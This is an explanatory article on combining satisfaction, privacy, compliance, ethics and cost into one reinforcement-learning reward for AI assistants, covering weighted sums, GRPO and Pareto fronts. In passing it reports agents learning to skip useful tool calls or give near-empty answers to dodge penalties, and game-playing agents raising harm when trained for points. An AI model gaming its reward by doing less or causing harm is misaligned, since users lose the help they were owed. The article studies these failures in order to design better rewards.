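# Combining user satisfaction with privacy, compliance, ethics and cost in one reward: weighted sums, dynamic scaling and the alternatives

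## One reward from several aims

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, a scoring rule gives the result a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. Nearly all the standard algorithms use a single number as the reward, but people who build an assistant for a clinic or a bank want satisfied users, data privacy, legal and ethical conduct, and running costs they can afford. These aims conflict often enough that no system can maximise all of them at once.

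Scalarisation turns the separate scores into one number, usually by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. This takes one line of code, but choosing the weights requires a good deal of judgement that the code doesn't show. Builders can also change the weights during training, put hard limits on some scores, rank the aims in a strict order, or train several systems and pick one at the end. How much these choices matter depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward.

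### What training does with a reward

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, set out the basic vocabulary. A policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation, usually in the form of probabilities. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the choice is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Each step can bring a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

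return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

A policy that chooses partly at random gets different returns on different tries. Its expected return is the average over all of them, and training looks for the policy with the highest average. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a common set-up in which only the finished response gets a score and there is no discounting, so the return is just that score.

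A score is hard to learn from without knowing how well the model usually does on the same prompt. A score of 0.7 is good if the model averages 0.4 and poor if it averages 0.9. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, the model's average score, and call the difference the advantage. Wang and colleagues show that this makes learning much less noisy without biasing its direction.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline cheaply. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a replacement for an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the baseline. With GRPO the trainer samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes for response i

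Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the reward of response i, mean is the group's average, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Say four responses earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages come out at roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the two better responses and pushes down the probability of every token in the two worse ones, harder where the advantage is larger. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching. One is a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one go, and the other is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

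A response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with those of the other responses in its group. *NGRPO* (2025) points out that if every response to a prompt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO, with 64 sampled responses per question, to raise a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Two years later, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) described GRPO and its variants as widely adopted. But the standard formula takes only one reward, rᵢ, per response, so anyone with four aims has to merge them first.

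### Several scores, one formula

A reward vector lists the scores that one response or episode earns, with one entry per aim, before they are merged into a single reward. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) describes language model training this way, with K separate rewards and therefore K expected returns. Vectors cannot always be ranked from worst to best. If one policy scores higher on satisfaction and another scores higher on privacy, the scores alone do not determine which policy is better.

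A scalarisation function settles it by turning the list into a single number. Liu and colleagues call the weighted version "common practice", and for an assistant with the aims above it looks like this:

R = w₁·satisfaction − w₂·privacy leakage − w₃·cost − w₄·rule or ethics violations

R is the number that GRPO uses as rᵢ, and it has one term for each scored aim. Satisfaction is how pleased the user is, or how good a judge finds the answer, for example on a scale from 0 to 1. Privacy leakage is the share of private items that reach a party who should not receive them. Cost covers money, computing or time. The violations score counts breaches of law, company policy or ethical standards, and may count serious breaches more heavily. The weights w₁ to w₄ are positive numbers that the builders choose. Leakage, cost and violations have minus signs because less of each is better.

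Roijers and colleagues make the weights sum to 1, and so does *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026). This is only a convention, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Doubling all four weights doubles every R but does not change the ranking of responses. Under GRPO, it does not change the advantages either, because the standard deviation it divides by also doubles.

Real formulas of this kind tend to be longer. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small language model to do jobs on a computer without using more access than the job needs. They used a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and this reward:

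R = 0.60·S + 0.20·E − 0.20·P − 0.05·U + 0.10·H − 0.75·B − 0.05·Fᵤ − 0.12·Fᵣ

S is success at the task, and E is whether the model gathered sufficient evidence for its answer. P is access beyond what the task required, with an extra penalty for accessing secrets. U grows with the number of actions and with pointless loops, so it acts as a cost term. H rewards handing the job to a human when that is appropriate. B is the severity of actions that the environment had to block, Fᵤ marks malformed or unsupported actions, and Fᵣ marks reads of forbidden files. The weights reflect a judgment about what matters, since one full unit of blocked-action severity subtracts 0.75 from the reward, more than the 0.60 that success at the task adds.

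The formula worked well, at least on Tu and Tu's own tasks. In the best of three training runs, the share of test episodes that succeeded without excess access rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, measured over 2,896 episodes on 500 tasks held back from training. On a smaller routine test, the untrained model scored 61.65% and the three runs scored 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29%. All three are large improvements, but the results varied noticeably with the random seed, even though the formula and weights were the same.

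### When no option is best at everything

Some comparisons need no weights. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so improving one term from any point on the front means worsening another.

Roijers and colleagues explain why this is useful. Their argument covers any scalarisation that meets a mild condition: an outcome's score rises if it gets better on some term and worse on none. Such a scalarisation never ranks a dominated policy first, whatever the weights. Builders can therefore discard dominated policies before anyone sets priorities. To choose among the remaining policies, they have to decide how much each aim matters.

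A small invented example makes this concrete. An assistant runs on a clinic's own machines and can consult a larger, more capable model that another company operates elsewhere. A patient wants help with a letter disputing a medical bill. The remote model would write a better letter, and the more it knows about the patient the better the letter gets. The assistant has three options:

| Option | What the assistant does | Satisfaction | Leakage |
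|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps everything local | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| B | Sends only part of the data | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | Sends everything useful | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Higher satisfaction and lower leakage are better. B has 0.10 more satisfaction than A but 0.20 more leakage. C has 0.20 more satisfaction than B but 0.30 more leakage, which puts it 0.30 above A on satisfaction and 0.50 above A on leakage. In every pair, the option with more satisfaction also has more leakage, so none of the three dominates another, and if these are the only choices, all three are on the Pareto front. A fourth option with satisfaction 0.65 and leakage 0.30 would be worse than B on both counts, so nobody who cares about the two aims would have a reason to pick it.

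Several research groups have trained systems that face this choice. *Privacy-R1* (2025) trains an agent that works with a remote model, using a reward that balances the judged quality of the final answer against the fraction of personal items the remote model saw. *Need to Know* (2026) trains a local model to rewrite the user's question before it leaves the trusted side, using a reward that combines privacy, how much essential content survives the rewriting, and length.

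*PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a medical assistant that, at the start of training, sent a personal detail to a remote model in about 51% of episodes. Training on accuracy alone lowered this only to 40.1%, while training with privacy terms in the reward lowered it to 6.6%. This is about what one would expect, since training on accuracy alone doesn't specifically reward protecting privacy.

Adding a term to the reward does not guarantee that the system learns from it. *PrivMeSA* also tested a privacy term based on how many patients in a registry would still match the details sent across all of a patient's visits. The untrained system already sent enough details to single out most patients, so nearly every response in a group scored equally badly on this term. Because GRPO learns only from differences within the group, the term gave it almost nothing to learn from. The resulting policy sent 6.34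 identifying details per visit, compared with 3.36 when the term scored each visit separately.

### When to settle the trade-off

Someone has to decide how much private data leakage to accept for a given gain in user satisfaction. They can decide this before, during or after training.

The most familiar approach is to decide beforehand how to balance the aims. The builders fix the weights and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. They can also set a limit, such as a maximum leakage rate, or a strict order of priority. A limit differs from a heavy weight because, according to Roijers and colleagues, any policy that breaks a limit ranks below every policy that keeps all of them, however well it does on everything else.

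Roijers and colleagues argue that converting a problem with several aims into one with a single reward takes two steps, and either can fail. Someone has to pick the scalarisation function, then build an ordinary single-reward problem whose returns match it. Roijers and colleagues are responding to a serious argument that deciding beforehand is always enough. It rests on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of one number. If so, any problem with several aims can be converted into a problem with one.

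The second step is easy for a weighted sum, because weighting and adding give the same result at every step or once at the end. It can be hard for a curved function. Suppose a builder wants a total of 3 on each of two aims, weights them equally, and scores an outcome by its worst shortfall. One step earns (0, 3) and the next earns (3, 0). Together they make (3, 3), which has no shortfall and scores zero. Scored separately, each step falls 3 short on one aim, so the two scores add up to about −3. Many standard algorithms depend on adding up rewards step by step, which gives the wrong answer here.

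An assistant that gets one score at the end of each conversation has no steps to add up, but it still faces the related question of whether results need to be good on average or in every conversation. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a commuter. If the employer is relaxed, the commuter can be late on some days as long as the average is good. If the employer fines every late arrival, each day has to go well. Privacy seems closer to the second case, because a patient whose records leak gets little comfort from a low average leak rate across other patients. The distinction can greatly affect which policy comes out best under a curved rule, but it makes no difference under a weighted sum.

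Hayes and colleagues worry most about how the scalarisation function is chosen. In practice, they argue, engineers guess at some rewards and penalties, train the system, look at its behaviour and adjust the numbers until the result seems acceptable. This process samples only a few of the possible trade-offs, so the result may be far from the best available. It also leaves engineers making decisions that belong to other people, who for the clinic's assistant would presumably be the clinic's managers, lawyers and patients. A single score also makes decisions hard to explain afterwards. If a robot smashes a vase, a system with one merged score can report only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but made the robot 0.5% more likely to hit the dog, and the owner could then dispute either the estimate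 or the priority.

Deciding during training means letting the weights change as the system learns. A builder may follow a schedule, or raise the weight on privacy when measured leakage goes up. Roijers and colleagues allow for a version in which learning and use alternate and the weights change over time, so the system may not yet know which weights will apply next. Hayes and colleagues add a case in which the system asks users about their preferences as it learns. This suits people who find it easier to rank a few concrete results than to name a weight for comfort.

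Deciding afterwards means training a set of policies with different trade-offs and then choosing one. Roijers and colleagues describe two situations that call for it. In the first, the weights become known only after planning has to start. For example, a city wants its transport system to cut both delays and pollution, but the price of pollution credits changes daily. If computing a new plan every day takes too long, the planners can prepare a set in advance and pick the right one once they know the price. In the second, nobody can state the weights. For example, a new train line would speed up travel but spoil a beautiful view, and the committee members deciding on it disagree about what the view is worth. They could estimate its value by measuring how far house prices fall, but people generally find it easier to choose between real alternatives than to weigh hypothetical ones.

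Like the committee, the clinic's managers may well not know what number to write for w₂ but still know which of A, B and C they can accept once they see them side by side. The objection is the amount of computation needed to produce those options. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a builder who commits to one set of preferences has to retrain from scratch when those preferences change, but that training many separate policies is very inefficient when each one is a large language model.

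## Measuring satisfaction, privacy, compliance, ethics and cost

Each entry in a reward vector comes from a measuring instrument, such as a button the user presses, a text search, a second language model or a price list. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the instrument records, so the instrument's errors also affect the policy.

### Satisfaction

The most direct way to measure satisfaction is to ask for a rating, but many users never leave one, and those who do often leave it before they know whether the system helped. The patient with the disputed bill can tell whether the letter reads well, but won't know for weeks whether it worked. Companies can instead record engagement, meaning how often or how long people use the system. Keerthana and Gupta (2025) argue in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* that engagement is a poor substitute for well-being,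 and that in mental health care a choice that maximises it can harm a vulnerable user. They propose a separate score for how well an action suits the user's emotional state. Their paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show whether this score would track well-being any better than engagement does.

Language model developers often rely on comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In the usual version, the reward model gives each response a score s, and

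P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities they imply fit the choices people made. If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 1 higher has a chance of about 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so nobody can tell from a score of 2 alone whether the user was satisfied.

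*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of such models against human comparisons of messages that AI agents had written while handling private information. Three small language models matched the human verdict on 43% to 52% of pairs before being trained for the task, and on 77% to 83% afterwards. The annotators agreed with one another on about 78% of pairs, so disagreement among people limits how accurate the models can get. Accuracy matters because when a model without this training was used as the reward, the agent ended up worse than it started.

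A model judge needs no special training. Developers give a capable language model the prompt, the response and grading instructions, and it returns a grade. PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark for AI agents, measures helpfulness this way, on a scale from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). Judges can be biased towards whichever response comes first, so Tamber and colleagues run every comparison in both orders and average the results. Judges can also favour their own writing, so Lan (2026), who used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, left OpenAI's models out of the results.

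### Privacy

The simplest way to measure leakage is to list the private items in a case and have a program calculate the fraction that leaked, roughly as *Privacy-R1* does.

The fraction doesn't account for who receives an item or why. A patient's date of birth belongs in a letter to a hospital but not in a restaurant booking. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its setting. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality). For an assistant, whether a flow is acceptable depends mostly on whether the task needs the item.

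In the clinic example, the letter should include the treatment date and the disputed charge, but probably not the patient's psychiatric history. The billing office has a right to the treatment date, but the company that runs the remote model may not, so the leakage of 0.50 for option C depends on an earlier decision about who may receive which information.

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a reward. Their method, CI-RL, gives a model a task and a mixed pile of personal information, some of which the task requires and some of which the setting forbids. A response that breaks the required format (a passage of reasoning, then an answer) earns −1. Any other response earns

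R = (required items present ÷ all required items) − (forbidden items present ÷ all forbidden items)

A response earns 1 if it includes all the required information and none of the forbidden information. It earns 0 if it shares everything or shares nothing.

GPT-4 generated 729 cases from short seeds, each combining a medium (email or chat), one of ten domains such as healthcare or finance, and a transmission principle. Of these cases, 590 were used for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for testing. In one case, a user wants to book a restaurant table for a private event. The booking requires a name, a date and the number of guests, but must not include a bank reference or a note about diabetes. GPT-4 also picked a keyword for each item of information, and the reward is calculated from a plain text search for those keywords in the answer. The model was trained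 with GRPO.

On the test cases, the share of answers that included every required item and no forbidden one rose from 29.7% to 48.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. PrivacyLens is a more demanding test because its cases are longer and involve tools. Its leakage rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final action reveals any sensitive item. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the results below. "Prompted" means the model was instructed to reason about contextual integrity but received no training.

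| Model | Leakage before | Leakage, prompted | Leakage after CI-RL | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness, prompted | Helpfulness after CI-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

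For three of the four models, CI-RL cut leakage by about a third and hardly changed helpfulness. Prompting alone cut Mistral's leakage slightly further but made the model much less helpful. Llama's overall leakage didn't fall, but it was so unhelpful to begin with that it often had little to leak. Lan reports that leakage among its helpful responses fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

Lan also tried different weights on the two fractions, using Qwen2.5-7B. PrivacyLens leakage was 38.5% when forbidden items counted a quarter as much as required ones, and 32.3% when they counted four times as much. Giving forbidden items more weight therefore reduced leakage, as expected, but not by much. On another benchmark, ConfAIde, the same model had to summarise meetings. After training, the share of summaries that leaked a secret fell from 80% to 30%, while the share that left out something important rose from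 10% to 15%.

Tamber and colleagues examined the CI-RL data and found several problems with the text search. In 28 of the 729 cases, the same value is on both lists, so the model gains and loses credit for the same words. About a tenth of the forbidden keywords have four characters or fewer and can match unrelated text. The search also misses paraphrases, so an agent that mentions the user's "blood sugar condition" reveals the diabetes without losing credit.

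Tamber and colleagues also doubt PrivacyLens, which Lan describes as a human-annotated benchmark. They report that a small language model from early 2024 extracted the sensitive items, and that these often include exactly what the user asked the agent to send. In one case a user wants to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, but the benchmark marks the dates she is free as sensitive, so an agent can score well only by ignoring her request. This makes the leakage figures less trustworthy. Bad labels alone probably don't explain the CI-RL results, though, because a model that had merely learned to ignore instructions should have become less helpful.

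Tamber and colleagues base the privacy judgment on human annotations. Their 599 annotators marked what each message leaked and what it wrongly left out, and a model judge uses these notes to compare new responses to the same prompt. They call a response clean if it neither leaks nor omits. For Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, the clean rate was 19.1% before training, 21.9% after training with the CI-RL reward and 32.6% after training with their judge. CI-RL reduced leaks from 56.1% to 38.3%, but omissions rose from 53.4% to 61.5%. Tamber and colleagues designed the test themselves, so it probably favors their method somewhat. However, *It Takes Two* (2026) also says that earlier training for contextual integrity often improves privacy but worsens task performance.

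Human judgment is an imperfect standard too, since the annotators agreed about leaks only 78.4% of the time. But their notes made the model judges more consistent with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), averaged 0.47 between pairs of judges on leaks without the notes and 0.71 with them.

Scoring one response at a time also misses leaks that build up. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from CIMemories, a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40. Running the same prompt five times brought them to 25.1%, because the model leaked different details on each run. Leak rates also depend on the test setting. When Microsoft moved PrivacyLens from written cases to live tools such as email, the leak rate of OpenAI's o3 model rose from 17.4%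 to 24.3% in tasks with two tools.

### Why differential privacy doesn't fit

Differential privacy is the best-known mathematical definition of privacy, and developers use it to protect the people whose records are in training data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S]

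With a small ε, one person's record has little effect on the output. At ε = 0.1, for example, it can make any given output at most about 10.5% more likely.

Differential privacy compares the probabilities of a response under two datasets, and a single response reveals neither probability. Suppose an assistant with access to a patient database answers "42". The procedure behind that answer is perfectly private if it always answers 42, whatever the database holds, but it is not private at any ε if it looks up a patient's age and prints it. A penalty computed from the response alone is the same in both cases. Repeated runs can expose a violation, but they can't establish the guarantee, because it covers every possible pair of datasets.

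Builders who want differential privacy therefore have to put it into the procedure, typically by adding calibrated random noise. They still need a leakage term, because a guarantee about the training data doesn't stop an assistant from forwarding a diagnosis that a patient has just typed.

### Compliance

Compliance seems easier to measure because the rules are written down. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuide* that a customer-service agent can break company policy either by doing something forbidden, such as granting a change to an ineligible customer, or by skipping a required step, such as an identity check. Checking only the outcome will miss many skipped steps. *CXBench* (2026) gives the example of a bank customer who disputes a transaction. The dispute ends up on file whether or not the agent followed the required process, so the agent passes a check of the final records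 either way.

*CXBench* uses both code and a model judge to evaluate its 120 tasks. The code checks things like the order of events and whether the agent had permission to use a tool, while the judge handles questions of meaning, such as whether a statement was misleading. *CXBench* warns that a pass doesn't establish that a real deployment would be legal. In a related approach, *Beyond IVR* (2026) represents each company procedure as a graph of steps and tests whether the agent follows a permitted path.

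An agent can comply with the rules without being very useful. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) contains 165 office tasks with at least one forbidden action, forbidden input or protected record. The model that most often respected all of these limits, in 95.2% of the tasks, ranked 14th among the sixteen runs overall. This may be partly because an agent that does little breaks few rules, but the benchmark can't isolate the cause. Builders can also measure compliance without rewarding it. In the airline task of *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a model judge scores the agent's compliance with policy, but that score has a weight of zero.

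Some checkers run while the agent works. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a second model that reads the whole conversation and checks every action that would change data against the written policy. It allows the action or blocks it with a message naming the missing step. Builders could also count these blocks in a violations term, much as Tu and Tu's formula counts blocked actions.

Law usually takes more interpretation than company policy. Hu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on cases under the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), HIPAA (which covers health information in the United States) and the EU AI Act. The model reads a case, reasons about who sends what to whom, and decides whether the law permits the conduct, prohibits it or doesn't apply. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Before this training, the model learned to imitate about 5,000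 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

The model's average accuracy ended at 88.29%, 17.64 points above the general-purpose model it was built from. Accuracy was already 87.36% after the imitation stage, so reinforcement learning with the reward added less than a point. Reinforcement learning added nothing on the AI Act cases, and its gain on HIPAA amounts to about one test case, because only 211 of the 6,348 cases concern HIPAA and four fifths of those were used for training. The GDPR figures slightly overstate every model's ability, because the right answer is "prohibited" in 78% of those cases.

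A more basic limit is that the model is rewarded for judging other people's conduct, and a model that recognises a violation can still commit one. Lan notes that PrivacyLens showed a sharp gap between how models answer questions about privacy and how they act as agents. The trained model therefore looks more useful for scoring another system's compliance than as an example of a compliant assistant. Hu and colleagues also leave out cases in which two laws conflict, which a real compliance office would have to handle.

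### Ethics

There is no agreed set of ethical rules, so much of the research starts from human behaviour or human labels. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) discuss an earlier method that rewards a system for behaving like the average person in a dataset. They doubt that such data is a good moral guide, since people drive too fast and act out of spite. They also point out that moral norms change, so a system trained on fixed data will eventually need retraining on new data.

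MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, uses labelled harms instead. Labels on each action record moral violations (such as deception, stealing and killing), the power the agent gains over the world and over others, and disutility (harm to other characters' well-being). The agent also earns points for reaching the game's goals, so researchers can compare reward and harm in the same playthrough.

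*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests several agents on ten of the games. The harm figures below are percentages of the harm caused by an agent that chooses its actions at random.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 | 176.62 |
| Trained with a harm penalty | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 | 106.26 |
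| Trained for points, then steered by harm classifiers | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 | 102.48 |

Training for points alone more than doubled the score and raised all three kinds of harm by 60% or more. The harm penalty, which dates from the original 2023 work, uses a classifier to predict how harmful an action is. If the prediction passes a threshold, training subtracts a fixed amount from the action's estimated value. This removed most of the extra harm and lowered the score by only about 7%.

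Mujtaba and colleagues designed a method that needs no retraining. Each time the trained agent chooses an action, the method mixes the agent's action probabilities with those of separate harm classifiers. An even mix lost nearly half the points and lowered average harm only slightly below the level reached with the harm penalty. The advantage is that builders can target one kind of harm. When only the classifiers' probabilities were used, killing fell to about 50% of the random agent's level, compared with 102% for the agent trained with the penalty.

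The classifiers detected 89.6% of the labelled harms on average. They learned only from examples that the human annotators agreed on, which presumably excludes many of the hardest moral questions.

### Cost

Cost is the easiest term to measure. If an assistant uses a model that charges by the token, one response costs

cost = p_in·n_in + p_out·n_out + tool fees

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. Latency is the time the user waits, in seconds. Many rewards use a simple count as a stand-in. Tu and Tu's formula penalises the number of actions, for instance, and *Need to Know* penalises length.

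Counts are a poor measure of cost when the things counted have different prices. A lookup in the clinic's own records is almost free and a call to the remote model isn't, but each counts as one tool call. Latency depends on the hardware and how busy it is, so the same response can score worse at busy times. Latency may also not match monetary cost, because two equally priced tool calls run in parallel cost twice as much as one but may take no longer.

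The more serious problem is that a system can always cut costs by doing less. Suppose each tool call subtracts 0.10 from the reward, and two calls to check the patient's record would raise expected satisfaction from 0.70 to 0.85. Making both calls would lower the total reward by 0.05, so training teaches the assistant to skip them. A leakage penalty also favors doing less, because an empty message leaks nothing. Tamber and colleagues had to add a penalty for short responses to prevent this. A response loses points if it is less than half the average length of two reference responses, and a nearly empty one loses 4 points. Ordinary scores in their system run from −2 to +2, so the penalty can cancel any advantage from saying nothing.

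Measurement itself costs money. The judge in *PrivacyAlign* compares every pair in a group of four responses, in both orders, which makes twelve judgments per prompt. Tamber and colleagues spent more than $500 on 14,700 calls to GPT-5.5 to get new labels for only ten CIMemories user profiles. These costs make a text search tempting to builders.

### Faults that no weights repair

When a trained system behaves badly, the obvious fix is to change the weights. This doesn't help if the fault is in the scores.

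One such fault is double counting. Suppose the assistant emails a diagnosis to the wrong person. This is both a leak and a HIPAA violation, so the leakage term and the violations term each rise by one unit. If the builders want every wrongful act to carry a penalty of 1, whether it is a leak, a violation or both, they need w₂ = 1, w₄ = 1 and w₂ + w₄ = 1, which is impossible. They have to redefine the terms so that each act counts once. The MACHIAVELLI labels overlap in the same way, since a killing will usually be physical harm too.

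Missed violations can be harder to notice. Detectors tend to miss particular kinds of violation, and a heavier weight can't correct for that. A text search misses paraphrases, for example, so their penalty is zero whatever the weight. Raising the weight may even make the problem worse, because it widens the gap in reward between naming the diabetes and hinting at it. If a detector missed one violation in ten purely at random, raising the weight by a ninth would restore the average penalty. Because real misses usually follow a pattern, the builders need a better detector and a separate check for leaks that isn't part of the reward.

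Yes-or-no scores don't measure severity. Keerthana and Gupta's proposed safety penalty is the same for every violation. Mujtaba and colleagues' disutility total for MACHIAVELLI counts the scenes in which the agent's action hurts someone, regardless of how badly. Weighting these scores doesn't help, because the weight applies equally to mild and grave violations. Fractional scores have a related flaw. CI-RL divides by the number of forbidden items, so leaking a diagnosis lowers the score by 0.5 if the list has two items and by 0.1 if it has ten. Tu and Tu's blocked-action term is better because it grades severity, but someone has to decide how many leaked phone numbers are as bad as one leaked diagnosis.

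## The weighted sum and the trade-offs it imposes

Builders who trust their scores still have to combine them into one reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the weighted sum as by far the most popular way to do this, and *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) confirms that it reduces the problem to standard reinforcement learning. But it also commits builders to a particular view of how the aims trade off, which they may not hold.

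### A weight is a price

Take the clinic's assistant with only two terms, and give satisfaction a weight of 1:

R = satisfaction − w·leakage

A change that adds ΔS to satisfaction and ΔL to leakage raises R exactly when ΔS is greater than w·ΔL. The weight w is therefore the amount of satisfaction that offsets one more unit of leakage. At w = 0.5, leaking another tenth of the patient's private items increases R if it adds more than 0.05 to satisfaction.

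With more terms, each pair has its own exchange rate, the ratio of the two weights. In Tu and Tu's formula, for example, one full unit of blocked-action severity cancels out 1.25 successful tasks. The formula's eight terms form 28 pairs, so anyone who picks the weights one at a time also sets 28 exchange rates, probably without looking at most of them.

These rates never change. Roijers and colleagues give an example where that is reasonable. A mine produces several minerals, each score is the number of kilos of one mineral, and each weight is that mineral's price per kilo, which stays the same however much the mine sells.

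A weighted sum applies the same penalty to every breach of a rule, however many came before it, which rarely suits violations. Suppose each breach subtracts 0.30 from the reward but lets the assistant raise satisfaction by 0.35. The best policy then breaks the rule whenever doing so would raise satisfaction by that much, because each breach adds a net 0.05. If the builders raise the penalty to 0.36, the best policy never breaks the rule. No fixed penalty produces a policy that allows a few breaches and then stops, although regulators and patients probably see a difference between one breach and a thousand. Builders who want to penalize later breaches more heavily need a curved penalty or a limit.

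### Why option B never wins

The three options for the billing letter show what a constant exchange rate does to a choice. Option A keeps everything local (satisfaction 0.60, leakage 0). B sends part of the data (0.70 and 0.20), and C sends everything useful (0.90 and 0.50). Their rewards at several weights are:

| w | A | B | C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | C |
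| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | C |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | A and C tie |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 | A |

C has 0.30 more satisfaction than A and 0.50 more leakage, so C scores higher than A when w is below 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, and A scores higher when w is above that. B scores higher than A only when w is below 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, and higher than C only when w is above 0.20/0.30 ≈ 0.67. No w meets both conditions, so B never has the highest score.

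B is on the Pareto front, and a manager could sensibly prefer it as a compromise, but tuning w will never produce it. Moving w from 0.59 to 0.61 takes the assistant from leaking half the patient's private items to leaking none.

A drawing makes the reason clear. Put leakage on the horizontal axis and satisfaction on the vertical axis, and mark A, B and C as points. All the points with the same reward R satisfy

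satisfaction = R + w·leakage

which is a straight line with slope w. A higher R moves the line up. To find the winner, slide the line upwards, keeping its slope, until it is about to leave the last of the options behind. Mathematicians call this a supporting line. Changing w tilts it.

At a leakage of 0.20, the segment from A to C has a height of 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.72, so B, at 0.70, lies just below it. A rising line of any slope therefore passes B before it has passed both A and C. Points like A and C are on the convex hull, the outline a taut string would make around the options. A weighted sum can select points on the hull but not Pareto-optimal points beneath it, such as B.

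Roijers and colleagues also give an example of this. A mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies two clients. If that site is poor enough, it falls below the convex hull, and there is no pair of mineral prices at which the weighted sum ranks it first.

### Mixing A and C

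Many papers state the problem more strongly. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026) calls weighted sums ineffective for approximating them. Both statements are right about non-convex fronts, but they apply to reinforcement learning only if its fronts are non-convex.

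A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Three separate points are not a convex set. But suppose the assistant may choose at random, and only averages count. If it uses A for 60% of patients and C for 40%, then

average satisfaction = 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.72

average leakage = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20

This mixture leaks as much as B and satisfies users slightly more, so it dominates B, which is no longer on the Pareto front. The assistant can reach any point on the segment from A to C by changing the proportions, so the front no longer has a dent.

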